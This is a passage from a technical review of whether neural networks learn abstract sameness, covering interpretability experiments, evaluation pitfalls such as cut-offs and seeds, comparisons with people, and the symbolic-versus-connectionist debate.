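|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one pair | none | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Judging one pair | separate descriptions | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Judging one pair | staged attention | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Comparing two pairs | none | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Comparing two pairs | separate descriptions | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
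| Comparing two pairs | staged attention | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Comparing two pairs | both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either signal is enough for one pair, but a network comparing two pairs needs both. With staged attention alone, it reaches 66.1% on its training images and stays at chance on new ones, so it seems to have memorized examples. For the network with both signals, an appendix to the paper gives 91.4% instead of 94.1%. The appendix also shows that attention between the two objects of a pair is the essential part of the staging, since no network without it did better than 51% on new images.

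These results show that the two stages make the relation easier to learn, but not that pretrained networks succeed because of them. The staging signal also identifies which patches belong to which object, which an ordinary network has to work out. Kim, Ricci and Serre's networks learned easily once the two objects were in separate images, so part of the benefit here may come from help with separating objects. The best network still lost 17 points on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, which would not happen if it had fully separated colour from shape.

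The researchers trained six transformers, five of them pretrained, on the 32 combinations without extra signals and found a similar link. Networks in which the colour and shape swaps were more successful did better on new combinations and on new colours and shapes. With so few networks, this is only suggestive.

### Objects early and relations late

Vision transformers that compare one or two pairs choose from a fixed set of outputs, whereas vision-language models answer in words. Minegishi and colleagues looked inside these language models as they chose between a relational match and an object match.

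At every layer, the researchers measured the activity produced by each of a trial's four images and calculated the cosine similarity of all six pairs. They then correlated these values with two ideal patterns. In the relation pattern, the relational match is similar to both samples and all other pairs are dissimilar. In the object pattern, the object match is similar to both samples instead. The two correlations are the layer's relation score and object score.

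Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in its family, had object scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 and relation scores of about −0.6 at every depth, and it chose the relational match in 50% of trials. In two larger models from the family, the object score started out higher than the relation score, but the relation score overtook it after about 45% of the layers in the 4B model and about 30% in the 9B model, and remained higher. The 4B model chose the relational match in 77% of trials and the 9B model in 89%.

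The two scores are not independent, because the patterns themselves have a correlation of −0.5. A layer with an object score of 0.8, for example, can't have a relation score above about 0.12. The smallest model's negative relation scores therefore mostly reflect its positive object scores. The crossover in the larger models is still informative, since the correlation between the patterns doesn't require it.

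The shape cue in the standard trials is a second problem. A late layer that grouped images by whether their shapes were uniform would also get a high relation score. The researchers checked the models on images without the cue, but they report the results only for the models' answers, not for the similarity scores.

If the relation score reflects what drives behaviour, it should rise and fall with the model's choices. The gap between the two scores did so in most cases. In five of six models, the largest gap grew steadily as the researchers put more objects in each image (correlations of 0.75 to 0.81). The exception was InternVL3-14B, with a correlation of 0.15, although its choices changed more than those of any other model. When object sizes varied randomly, the gap in Gemma-4-E4B's late layers fell from 0.24 to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.06, and its relational choices fell from 78%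 to 69%.

### Three heads and a second route

Minegishi and colleagues intervened on single attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to find out which parts of the model cause its choice. They ran each trial twice, with the relational match as Image A and then as Image B. Just before the model answered, they copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured the change in the model's preference for "A" over "B". Most heads had almost no effect. One head near the end of the network strongly supported the relational match, and one in the middle supported the object match. In five other models from three families, the head with the strongest relational effect was always in the second half of the network.

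The researchers then removed heads by setting their output to zero and ran 30 difficult trials in both orders, giving 60 judgments per condition.

| Heads set to zero | Relational choices, direct answer | Relational choices, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest relational heads | 50.0% | 100% |

Without the three heads, the model performed at chance when it answered directly, but it chose the relational match every time when it reasoned in writing first.

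The right-hand column shows that the relation can't be only in those heads, although the direct answers might suggest that it is. While the model writes, it can put the pattern into words and then read its own text, evidently without needing the three heads. The researchers leave open how this second route works and limit their account of two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations, to direct answers.

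The heads may not compute the relation even for direct answers. The two runs in the patching experiment differ only in which letter belongs to the relational match, so a head that only carries the chosen letter to the output would also have a large effect. The model's chance score after the heads were removed is consistent with this. If the heads had computed the relation and the object circuit were still intact, removing them should have left the model choosing the object match and scoring well below 50%. A model that no longer has the letter available and always answers "A" scores exactly 50%. The similarity scores also show relations in other models' middle layers, well before the depth of Gemma-4-26B's strongest head.

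A claim that a relation has a location can therefore refer to where the network compares the objects, where it stores the result, or where it uses the result to produce a particular kind of answer. If removing a part lowers a score, that shows only that the kind of answer being scored depended on the part. Before concluding that a network has lost the relation, a tester should ask for the answer in another form, such as a written rule or a drawing of a new example. The evidence for the second route is also narrow, since it comes from one model and 60 judgments per condition, but 60 correct out of 60 makes a true rate below about 95% unlikely.

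Minegishi and colleagues also tested two Gemma-4 models with the relational heads removed on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC grid puzzles, presented as pictures. They used 66 puzzles for the 26B model and 80 for the 31B model. Because the intact 26B model completed only about 23% of whole grids correctly, they counted correct cells instead. In both models, removing the three relational heads lowered the score more than removing three random heads did. The researchers conclude that the models use the same circuit for other abstract puzzles.

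This comparison is biased towards the researchers' conclusion. They chose the relational heads for their large effect on answers, while most heads have hardly any, so removing a random set is likely to do less damage on any task. Heads with an equally large effect on a task without relations, such as naming a colour, would be a fairer comparison. The experiment does make it less likely that the relational heads only carry the letters "A" and "B", because removing them also affected puzzles whose answer is a grid.

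### From a few features to new rules

All the internal evidence described so far comes from narrow sets of images. Lepori and colleagues used 16 shapes and 16 colours, with every object inside its own block of patches. Minegishi and colleagues used three shapes, three colours and three sizes, and they could examine the internals only of models with public weights, which excludes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison that works for 16 colours may still fail on objects that need a different kind of description. The behavioural results give some reassurance. A second CLIP transformer, with larger patches, scored 95.8% on single pairs with new shapes and colours and 90.5% on comparisons between pairs, though the score on comparisons between pairs fell to 86.2% when training included only 32 combinations.

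In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) try to predict from a network's activity how well it will do on relations it hasn't trained on. They used rows of three panels that follow a rule, such as "constant shape", where the shape stays the same across the row. They trained four kinds of network from scratch to recognize 35 rules and held out another five. For each held-out rule, they gave the network a sample row and two other rows, one of which followed the same rule. They counted a trial as correct if the network's representation of the sample was closer to its representation of that row than to its representation of the other.

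All the rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points in the network's activity. The researchers borrowed a theory from object recognition, in which the error rate depends on a signal-to-noise ratio between two such clouds, *a* and *b*:

SNR = (‖Δ*x*‖² + *R*_b²/*R*_a² − 1) / √(1/*D*_a + ‖Δ*x*·*U*_a‖² + ‖Δ*x*·*U*_b‖²)

Here Δ*x* is the distance between the centres of the clouds, measured in units of the first cloud's radius *R*_a, and *R*_b is the radius of the second. *D*_a is the number of directions in which the first cloud spreads appreciably. The last two terms grow when the clouds spread along the line between their centres. The error rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR. An SNR of 0 gives an error rate of 50%, 1 gives about 16%, and 2 gives about 2%.

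The calculated error rates closely matched the measured ones for all four networks. This is less of a forecast than it may seem, because the theory needs the clouds for the held-out rules, and a researcher has to show the network labelled examples of those rules to get them. The test also depends on the distances between representations that the theory describes, since it counts which of two distances is smaller. The theory is useful for explaining why a network fails. For instance, the networks did worse on the types of rule whose clouds lay closer together.

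The explanation has not yet led to a better network. Shang and colleagues trained their best design to maximize the SNR directly, but its 16.2% error on held-out rules was not significantly different from the error with ordinary training. Another established method for separating classes gave a higher error, 22.7%.

During training, the clouds for the held-out rules moved into a small set of directions that the 35 training rules already occupied. This pushed the clouds further apart but let them vary in fewer directions. The network thus handles a new rule largely in terms of the old ones, much as the CLIP transformer in the experiment with invented colours could compare sums of familiar colour values but not random ones. In both cases, how far the network can extend the relation seems to depend on what the training images covered.

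Pretrained networks may also represent relations other than sameness. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) identifies which of 794 ARC puzzle types a pair of input and output grids belongs to, using the difference between a network's representations of the two grids. When the pair was randomly recoloured, this difference still identified the type in 58% to 60% of cases for pretrained image networks, compared with 14% to 28% for simpler controls and 0.13% for guessing. The difference therefore captures something about the change itself and not only its colours. Like the probe on untuned CLIP, this test measures what a researcher can read out of the network.

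A tester could use the geometry to predict which new families of objects a network will fail on in the same-different task. Before testing a family, the tester would measure how much of the variation in the network's representations of those objects lies in the directions that the training objects already occupy. The network should fail on families with a low share. If it fails on families with a high share, it must have some other weakness.

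## When a failed test does not show that the relation is absent

A network that fails on new objects may have learned a shortcut that doesn't work on them. But it may also have learned the relation and put its cut-off between "same" and "different" in the wrong place, or the new objects may be too faint for it to tell apart. If it never learned the task, the training may be at fault. Low accuracy alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, so a tester has to check each one.

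### Two ways of training the same network

Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the small convolutional networks of Kim, Ricci and Serre, with two, four or six convolutional layers, and trained them in two ways on the same images. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that minimizes the total error over all ten versions of the task:

*L* = Σₜ *L*ₜ(φ)

Here *L*ₜ is the error on version *t*. The researchers compared this with a form of meta-learning called MAML, which looks for starting weights θ that give a low error after one training step on any version:

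*L* = Σₜ *L*ₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇*L*ₜ(θ)

The gradient ∇*L*ₜ(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. Each round of training used images of a single version. A copy of the network took this step on 4 to 10 labelled images, and its error on three other images determined how the starting weights changed. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes such rounds as practice at generalizing from a training set to a test set.

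Both kinds of training used about 100,000 images. After ordinary training, accuracy averaged almost exactly 50% at all three depths, although the two-layer network learned two of the versions, reaching 99% on scrambled polygons and 80% on lines. After meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten versions, while the two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them. The six-layer network's failure after ordinary training therefore can't be because its architecture is unable to represent a solution or because the images contain too little information.

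Gupta and colleagues compared the two training methods on the same images but with different learning rates, 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.0001 for the updates to the starting weights. Steps that are too large can stop a network from learning, so a tester should also try ordinary training at the lower rate. Tartaglini and colleagues tried five learning rates for each kind of network and kept the best.

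Gupta and colleagues suggest that meta-learning encourages abstraction because low-level features, such as the angles of particular shapes, seldom help on a second set of images. But both sets in each round come from the same version of the task, so a cue that works throughout that version would help on both. A stricter design would take the training step on one version, such as polygons, and measure the error on another, such as arrows.

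### Did the network practise on the held-out family?

When the researchers held out each version in turn, the six-layer network reached about 95% or more on every version except arrows, lines and scrambled polygons. To interpret these scores, a tester needs to know whether the network took a training step on labelled images of the held-out version before the test.

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, and its error is (θ − 1)² on one version and (θ + 1)² on another. Ordinary training on both ends at θ = 0, where the total error is 2. With a step size of α = 0.5, one gradient step moves the weight from any starting point to 1 for the first version or −1 for the second, so the total error after the step is 0. A start at θ = 0 would therefore be perfect by the meta-learning objective, although the network solves neither version there.

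Gupta and colleagues say that the held-out test used the same parameters as before, which implies that the network was also trained on the held-out version, though they don't say so explicitly. If it was, the result shows that the network can learn a new kind of object from at most ten labelled examples. That is a real achievement, but a weaker one than judging the new objects without any labelled examples of them.

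To settle the matter, the tester can score the starting weights with no training step, score the ordinarily trained network after the same step on the same labelled images, and score the starting weights after a step on a different version. If the starting weights already reach 95%, the network had learned something that applies to the new version before seeing any of its labels.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

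A network usually computes a score for "same" and gives that answer when the score is above a cut-off. Training places the cut-off where it suits the training images. Suppose a new family of objects produces these scores, and the cut-off is 2.0:

| True relation | Scores for four images |
|---|---|
| Same | 3.9, 3.7, 3.6, 3.2 |
| Different | 3.4, 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 |

The network answers "same" to all eight images and scores 50%, the score expected from a network that has learned nothing. With a cut-off of 3.5, it would get seven of the eight right.

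The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Puebla and Bowers used, is the fraction of pairs of one "same" and one "different" image in which the "same" image scores higher. This holds for 15 of the 16 pairs here, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. The exception is the pair in which the "same" image scores 3.2 and the "different" image scores 3.4. The ROC curve plots the share of "same" images that the network would call "same" against the share of "different" images that it would call "same", for every possible cut-off.

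Tartaglini and colleagues report the AUC for CLIP-pretrained networks in an appendix, and some of the networks' worst transfer scores look quite different by that measure. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy with the best possible cut-off, assuming that the scores for "same" and "different" images follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2) and the best accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

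| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | Estimated best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | characters | squiggles | 55.3% | 0.93 | 85% |
| Transformer | coloured shapes | characters | 55.4% | 0.91 | 83% |
| Transformer | coloured shapes | squiggles | 50.0% | 0.62 | 59% |
| Transformer | photographs | squiggles | 50.0% | 0.63 | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | photographs | squiggles | 50.1% | 0.83 | 75% |

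The transformer trained on characters seems to have failed on squiggles mainly because of its cut-off. The one trained on coloured shapes would do badly on squiggles with any cut-off. The two networks trained on photographs both have about 50% accuracy on squiggles, but ResNet-50 ranks the pairs much better.

Changing the cut-off cannot fix some failures. On the lines version, where the "different" objects are mirror images, the transformer trained on squiggles had an AUC below 0.5, so it tended to give mirror images a higher "same" score than exact copies. On connected squares, its average score was 3.73 for "same" images and 3.76 for "different" ones. On connected circles, the averages were 4.0 and 3.2, so a higher cut-off would help.

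A tester who moves the cut-off should choose it on one set of objects from the new family and measure accuracy on a different set from that family. If half the images are "same", the median score is a reasonable choice and needs no labels. Networks can err in either direction. The transformer nearly always erred towards "same", but an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 trained on squiggles more often called identical objects "different" when they were coloured shapes or photographs.

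A high AUC is only limited evidence that a network has learned abstract sameness. Abstract sameness is a yes-or-no function that applies to any two items, so a network that needs a new cut-off for each family doesn't compute it, even if it ranks pairs by similarity very well. It could also be ranking them by a shortcut such as colour. The labelled images in Gupta and colleagues' rounds may have helped partly by moving the cut-off, which is another reason to score the ordinarily trained network after the same step.

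### Unlucky training runs

Researchers usually train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Tartaglini and colleagues trained their best transformer on squiggles five times. Most runs transferred almost perfectly to the other three families, but one did much worse on all three. Two of the five runs of the CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 trained on characters also did poorly.

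According to the researchers, these runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training images, yet that difference determined whether a network found a solution that worked on other families. A group that trained the transformer only once would have had about a one in five chance of reporting that it couldn't generalize.

Five training runs give only a rough idea of how common failure is. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Even failure in all five runs doesn't rule out success, because a method that succeeds 45% of the time would fail all five about 5% of the time. A tester who wants to claim that a kind of network can't learn the relation should train it many more times and report every run.

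If a tester picks the run that transfers best to photographs and then reports only that run's accuracy on photographs, the score is biased upwards. The tester should choose the run using one new image family and report its accuracy on another.

### Differences that are too small to see

A network can fail a sameness test because it can't make out the objects. The program for SVRT problem 1 draws outlines one pixel wide. Tartaglini and colleagues found these very hard to see at their image size, with objects 64 pixels wide on a 224-pixel background, and thickened them to three pixels. If the networks had failed with the thin lines, the cause could have been poor visibility.

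A network can also fail a test because the lines are drawn differently, even though the property under test is unchanged. In *Five points to check*, Funke and colleagues trained a network to detect closed outlines. It still worked when they added corners, used curves or removed the distracting fragments, but its performance fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. They conclude that the network solved the task differently from people, but add that proving it had no concept of closedness is just as hard as proving it had one.

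Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found that visibility may explain the weakest results of a much more successful network. Their method, Glimpse-based Active Perception, imitates eye movements. It scores each point in an image by how much a small patch there differs from its neighbours, which picks out corners and edges. It takes a close-up at the highest-scoring point, blanks out a small circle around it, and repeats this at the next highest until it has 15 close-ups. A second network receives the close-ups and their positions. In the best version, comparisons between close-ups determine only how the network combines the positions, so it is less able to rely on what the objects look like.

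Kolner and colleagues trained this version on the original SVRT curves without pretraining. It averaged 89.6% on thirteen unfamiliar families from Puebla and Bowers, compared with 71.2% for a ResNet. A plain transformer scored 50.0% when given the whole image and 76.3% when given the close-ups, so its failure on the whole image was due at least partly to how the image was presented.

The best version did slightly worse on only two families, straight lines and rectangles. Kolner and colleagues show "different" pairs from these families that people might also struggle to tell apart. Two irregular polygons differ in many places, but two straight lines can differ only in length, and two rectangles only in their proportions. The researchers also shrank every image to 128 pixels on a side. If an image started at 224 pixels, lines of 40 and 42 pixels would become 22.9 and 24.0 pixels long.

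The close-ups may make the problem worse because they are sharp in the centre and coarse further out, which the researchers note can lose information about distant parts of the image. The ends of a short line look like the ends of a long one, so the network has to tell them apart using parts that it sees less clearly or in separate close-ups.

To check whether the network fails because the difference is too small for it to detect, a tester can vary the difference from one pixel to twenty and plot the accuracy at each step. If accuracy stays low even when one line is twice as long as the other, poor resolution can't be the cause. If accuracy rises with the difference, poor resolution could be the cause, but so could a cut-off for "same" that is too low. The AUC for the smallest differences helps to tell these apart. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the network's score doesn't reflect the difference,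 and a high AUC suggests that it does but the cut-off is too low. The transformer trained on squiggles gave identical rectangles somewhat higher scores on average than different ones, so it could detect the difference to some extent.

Crowding is another possible cause of failure. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that their transformer may fail on arrows because the two arrows sometimes overlap or lie closer together than any objects in its training images. Moving the arrows apart would test this.

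One plausible explanation for a failed test, that objects are harder for a vision transformer to recognize when they straddle several of its patches, turns out to be wrong. Tartaglini and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained transformers on photographs of objects that were either aligned with the patches or placed anywhere. Both kinds of training gave perfect accuracy on new photographs. On coloured shapes, the transformer with 16-pixel patches scored 85.6% after training on aligned objects and 91.0% after training on unaligned ones.

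### People as the yardstick

Many conclusions about networks come from comparing them with people, but the two are seldom given the same test. Kim, Ricci and Serre compared networks of up to six layers and concluded that sameness probably requires feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory. Funke and colleagues tested this again with a ResNet-50, which is much deeper and has no feedback connections. They pretrained it on ImageNet, trained it on 28,000 images per puzzle instead of a million, and reached high accuracy on all 23 SVRT puzzles.

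Funke and colleagues showed that feedback isn't strictly necessary for these puzzles, though it may still make them easier to learn. They changed both the network's depth and its pretraining, so their experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Tartaglini and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 scored 49.8% on new squiggles when trained from scratch and 84.8% after ImageNet pretraining, which suggests that pretraining accounted for much of the improvement. Funke and colleagues tested only new images of the same puzzles, so they refuted the claim that the task was out of reach but didn't show that their network had learned abstract sameness.

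With only 1,000 training images, Funke and colleagues' network did worse on sameness puzzles than on spatial ones. People need only a few examples, but Funke and colleagues argue that this doesn't show people have a mechanism the network lacks, because people come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience and nobody knows how they would do without it. The result for a single design can also depend on the number of training images. Kolner and colleagues' transformer with close-ups averaged 59% on the eleven sameness puzzles after 100 training images and 95% after 10,000.

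Another experiment by Funke and colleagues shows that the choice of images can create a difference between people and machines. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognized the object fell by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.14 for machines shown the same crops. The earlier researchers concluded that people use features that machines lack.

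Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure but stopped cropping when a network, rather than people, failed to recognize the image. The network's recognition then fell by 0.99. People and the network both have a sharp limit, but at different crops, and the first study had looked for the machines' limit at the crops where people reached theirs.

The same mistake is possible in the same-different task. Near misses that people can just tell apart may differ by far less than a network can resolve at its image size. A fairer design would first measure the smallest difference that people and the network can each detect, then test each on differences well above its own limit. Funke and colleagues also advise testers to state any remaining mismatch, such as viewing time, which has no direct equivalent for a network that processes each image once.

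*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Seven of the twenty people tested by Fleuret and colleagues failed the SVRT puzzle that allows changes of size and rotation, so a network that fails it has fallen short of a perfect score but not necessarily of human performance.

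### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A person who loses track of a long sentence with many nested clauses may know the grammar but run out of memory. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

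Firestone gives examples from psychology of failures that may hide an ability and failures that more likely show it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

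Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and fitting the task to each. In the same-different task, a tester could show people the shrunken 128-pixel images that the network receives. Fitting the task to a vision-language model might mean removing random variation from the objects, since Minegishi and colleagues found that this variation made models less likely to choose the relational match.

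When a network has to be trained on the task, it is harder to tell whether it lacked the relation or just failed to show it. Thickening the lines in the test images, like testing babies with a puppet show, gives the network an easier way to demonstrate what it has already learned. Meta-learning changes what the network has learned, so success afterwards can't show that the network that failed had already learned the relation.

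### When a failure should count

Someone who believes that networks can learn sameness could blame every failed test on something else, such as the seed, the line width or the training method. But tests can't support a belief that no result could count against. These explanations are useful only if the tester is clear about what fixing each suspected problem can show and decides beforehand when to stop.

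Repairs support different claims, even when the final test rules out shortcuts:

| What the tester changes | What a pass then supports |
|---|---|
| The cut-off | the trained network already ranked the pairs correctly |
| The size, spacing or line width of the test objects | the trained network judges sameness when it can see the objects |
| The random seed | this training procedure sometimes produces the relation |
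| The training method | this architecture can learn the relation |
| The architecture | some network can learn the relation |

Changing the cut-off or the test objects doesn't change the trained weights, so a later pass can show that the network had learned the relation despite failing at first. A new seed, training method or architecture produces a different network, and its pass doesn't show that the first one had learned the relation. Gupta and colleagues' success is evidence about what small convolutional networks can learn, but the ones they trained in the ordinary way still couldn't do the task.

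Each excuse for a failed test should also lead to a prediction that could turn out false. If the cut-off is to blame, the AUC should be high. If the objects are too faint, enlarging them should help, and the network should also struggle with a simple control question, such as which line is longer. The tester should drop any excuse whose predictions fail.

A network that has not learned the relation can also pass by luck if the tester tries enough settings. A network that guesses has about an 8% chance of getting at least 36 of 60 images right. If a tester tries twenty combinations of settings on 60 images each, the chance that at least one reaches 60% by guessing is about 80%. The tester should list the repairs in advance, report all of them, and confirm any success on objects not used to choose the settings.

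Some failures remain after this process. The transformer trained on squiggles labels about 96% of photographs and their mirror images "same". It classifies ordinary pairs made from the same photographs well, so it can detect the objects. On the lines version, its AUC is below 0.5, so changing the cut-off would not help. If the tester has defined mirror images as different, this network doesn't compute the relation, even if a differently trained one might.

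## Symbolic and connectionist readings of the same results

A network can pass many of the tests described so far and still make errors that seem odd to a person. For example, one CLIP transformer trained on squiggles judges sameness almost perfectly for photographs and coloured shapes, but labels mirror images as the same. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about how to interpret networks that follow a rule in some cases and not in others. In the symbolic reading, sameness is an operation over variables, like the *x* and *y* of algebra, and a system with this operation can immediately apply it to any value. In the connectionist reading, a network can learn the relation from examples without built-in symbols, and its success may be gradual and uneven.

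### Sameness as an operation over variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) described thinking as computation on structured symbols. They contrasted this with connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units that neither store nor manipulate such symbols. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that people extend universal rules to arbitrary items, and that the networks popular at the time could not learn to do so beyond the region their training examples covered.

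In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) explains what such a rule requires. To apply *f*(*x*) = *x*, a system must be able to substitute any value for *x*, including one it has never encountered. Looking up the answer in a finite table doesn't count. The system must distinguish variables from their values, represent a relation between variables, assign a value to a variable, apply the operation to any value, and learn the relation from examples.

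Marcus concentrates on functions like copying because each new input needs a new output, so a network can't succeed by memorizing outputs. He is less certain what to conclude from functions with only two possible answers, such as "is this number odd?" The same-different function *S* also has only two, so by his standard, judging new objects correctly is weaker evidence of an operation over variables than copying them correctly would be. A tester could ask the network to produce the missing partner of a "same" pair instead of judging a complete pair.

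Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, add that the system must keep track of which object plays which role. Someone who knows that *x* is larger than *y* and *y* is larger than *z* can infer that *x* is larger than *z* without knowing what the three things are. To do this, a network must represent "larger" with the same units whichever object fills the role, and it must be able to attach those units to an object and detach them again. Hummel and Heaton call this dynamic binding.

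They think binding is necessary but not sufficient, because some animals seem to have it without symbolic thought. From 17 simulations, they conclude that a system must also combine several bindings into one relation and map one relation onto another. A relation with a fixed argument doesn't require these abilities, since "the distance between the glass and my hand" can be stored as a property of the glass. Similarly, a same-different test is badly designed if one of the two objects is always the same reference shape, because a network can learn "looks like the reference" without ever relating two freely varying objects.

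Baker and colleagues explain their networks' failure in a similar way. Convolution suits concrete local patterns, but abstract relations may need a mechanism that represents a relation separately from the things it relates. Puebla and Bowers's results fit this reading, because their ResNets did worse when the relation stayed the same and only the drawing style changed.

### Copying odd numbers after training on even ones

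Marcus's best-known example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so if the network trains only on even numbers, its last digit never changes. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, lists typical answers from a network with one hidden layer:

| Input | Kind of number | People | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | odd | 0011 | 0010 |
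| 1001 | odd | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | odd | 1111 | 1110 |

A simpler network, with four input units connected directly to four output units, shows why. Each output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. After each example, training changes the weight from input *i* to output *j* by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = η (*t*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ) *x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the input, *o*ⱼ the output, *t*ⱼ the correct output and η a small constant. The last input is always 0, so the weights from it never change. Suppose they all started at 0.1. By the end of training, the weights from each of the first three digits to its own output are 1, and their other weights are 0. Given 1111, the network outputs 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, which rounds to 1110. To copy the last digit it would need a weight of 1 there, but it received no signal to learn one.

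The formula also contains no information about the other outputs, so learning to copy digits one to three doesn't help with digit four. Marcus calls these two properties training independence. Hidden layers let the outputs influence one another a little, but he argues that this isn't enough.

The problem also arises with units the network has used. In another simulation, Marcus trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers (turning 1110 into 0001) but to copy only the even ones, with an extra input indicating which to do. It failed to copy 1111, although it had often used the last digit for inversion.

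Marcus considers the network's prediction of another 0 a sound inference, because the last digit was 0 in every training example, but he points out that people make a different inference. He allows an exception for a network in which a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity. That network has only one weight to learn, and once the weight is 1, it can copy any number. In his view, such a network has implemented the rule and is not an alternative to rules.

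### The same gap in comparisons of objects

The argument also applies to comparison. Suppose a network compares two four-digit binary numbers after training only on even ones. The last digits were always 0 in training, so the weights from them are still at their small starting values. The pair 1010 and 1011 therefore produces almost the same signal as 1010 and 1010, and the network answers "same".

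Fine-tuning on Tartaglini and colleagues' masked shapes, which were all the same grey, comes close to a visual version of this experiment. When colour varied in the test, the CLIP ResNet-50 largely ignored it, as Marcus's argument predicts. The CLIP transformer took colour into account, so it extended the comparison to a property that had never varied during fine-tuning.

The transformer isn't a clear counterexample, because it had seen colour images in pretraining. Experience with colour alone might not explain its success, since Marcus's network had experience with the last digit too, but CLIP pretraining might also have trained the transformer to compare colours. A better test would use a network whose earlier training did not encourage such comparisons.

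### Changing the code or the architecture

Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, argued that Marcus's copying task is surprisingly easy to solve. They trained networks on even five-digit numbers and tested them on odd ones. A plain one-layer network had a squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers. If the errors are summed over the digits, that is about what it would get by always copying the first four digits correctly and getting the last one wrong. Each of four changes reduced the error to below 0.00005.

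One change swapped 0 and 1 in the input code, so that the last unit was always on during training and its weight could change. Another forced the network to preserve everything in the input, so only the last output could carry the last digit. Mitchell and colleagues call the swapped code a cheap hack, and say that both changes would fail if more than one digit were fixed. A convolutional network succeeded because it applied the same weights to every digit. The last solution converted the digits into a single number before passing them to the network, which is the exception Marcus allows. It works for numbers of any size, but Mitchell and colleagues admit that it avoids the original difficulty.

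These results show that the failure depends on how researchers represent the numbers and connect the units. In each case, though, they built in something that made copying the last digit the natural solution, so the results don't show that an ordinary network discovers the rule on its own. With convolution, they built in the assumption that all digits should be treated alike, which is close to what Marcus means by an operation over variables.

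*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) objects that the copying task is ambiguous. The input and output units are separate sets, and nothing in the training data pairs the last input with the last output. People find the answer obvious because the correspondence stands out to them. The objection is good for the copying task but weaker for vision networks, which encode both objects in an image with the same filters or patch weights and so already represent them in a shared format.

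More generally, training data can't settle what a network should do outside the range they cover. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that infinitely many processes fit any finite training range equally well and disagree outside it, so choosing between them depends on the representation and type of model. Likewise, a person who answers 1111 is relying on a preference for simple rules that did not come from the four training examples.

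Some standard networks, those built from straight-line pieces, can extend a pattern exactly beyond their training range if the target also consists of straight pieces and all its bends lie inside that range, according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026). Such a network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it trains on only three, it won't continue the pattern through the other 47. The gap between two numbers, |*x* − *y*|, has a single bend, along the line *x* = *y*, where every "same" pair lies. A network could therefore learn to measure the gap from a small range of numbers and apply it to much larger ones.

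In practice, small errors in the weights have larger effects on larger inputs. A network that learned 1.00*x* − 0.99*y* would compute a difference of 0.05 for two fives and 5 for two five-hundreds. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports a similar problem in networks trained to copy their input. When trained on numbers from −5 to 5, they made errors that grew rapidly outside that range, and the errors were worse with more strongly nonlinear activation functions.

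### Equality without built-in symbols

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agree with Marcus that some networks can't extend equality to new items, but they attribute this to the way researchers represented the items. They distinguish four kinds of code:

| Code | How it represents a red square | What a network can't handle |
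|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | one unit is on, all others are off | any new object |
| One unit per property | the "red" and "square" units are on | objects with a new property |
| Random vector | a list of random numbers | nothing in principle |
| Pretrained vector | a random list, adjusted until a classifier can read properties such as "red" from it | nothing in principle |

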